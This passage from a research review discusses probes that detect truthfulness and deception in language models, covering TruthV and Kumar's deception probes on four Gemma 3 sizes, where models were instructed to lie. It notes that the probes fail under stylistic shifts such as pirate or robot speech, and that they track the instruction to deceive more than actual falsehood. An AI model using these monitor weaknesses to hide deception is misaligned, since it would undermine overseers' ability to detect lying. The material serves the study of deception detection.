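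The same problem affects TruthV, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe as training-free in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*. Part of each layer in a language model adds up many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text. TruthV treats each number as a small classifier that picks the answer for which the number is highest. It keeps the 0.1% of classifiers that do best on 30 labelled questions and combines their votes.

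TruthV therefore trains no weights but does use labels. Thirty yes-no labels can carry up to 30 bits, while fixing the sign of a CCS probe takes only one. TruthV's average accuracy over ten multiple-choice datasets rose with size, from 70.3% to 78.4% between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and from 66.0% to 70.2% between the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. On TruthfulQA, however, the two Llama 2 models differed by only 0.25 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the signals become more pronounced in larger models, but as with LAT, the larger models may just know more of the answers.

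### Deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3

Even with labels, a trend across model sizes can depend on the data used to fit the probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to distinguish a system prompt asking for honest answers from one asking for deliberately false answers. The probes did so almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

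The probes got worse when the model answered in another style, such as that of a pirate or a robot, and on the 27B model they fell to chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on four others. The average AUROC was 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model, so the apparent disadvantage of larger models disappeared, at least for the two sizes he retested.

More varied data may not help a label-free method in the same way, since mixing prompt templates made CCS fail on Mistral-7B but barely affected a probe trained with labels.

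These probes also don't detect falsehood, but seem to respond to the instruction to deceive or to an intention that follows from it. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the right answer despite its instructions. On the 4B and 27B models, the probes did just as well on those examples as on the real lies.

One of Kumar's experiments is still close to a label-free comparison across model sizes. He restricted the probes to the first few principal components of the activations. With only one component, labels can do little more than choose the sign, as in the label-free methods. The share in the table is calculated like the ceiling share, but from AUROC.

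| Gemma 3 model | Depth of best layer | AUROC, full labelled probe | AUROC, first component | Share | AUROC, first five components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31% | 0.999 | 0.609 | 22% | 0.908 |
| 4B | 97% | 0.998 | 0.661 | 32% | 0.981 |
| 12B | 48% | 0.999 | 0.804 | 61% | 0.938 |
| 27B | 44% | 1.000 | 0.672 | 34% | 0.990 |

The ceiling for a labelled probe is the same at all four sizes, so it can't explain the differences in the first component. The first component's share nearly triples from 1B to 12B and then falls by almost half at 27B. This pattern is too irregular to call a trend in either direction, given only four models with best layers at such different depths. The results in the last column are more encouraging for Burns's idea of listing several candidates. On the 27B model, the most prominent direction missed most of the signal, but the top five together contained almost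 all of it.
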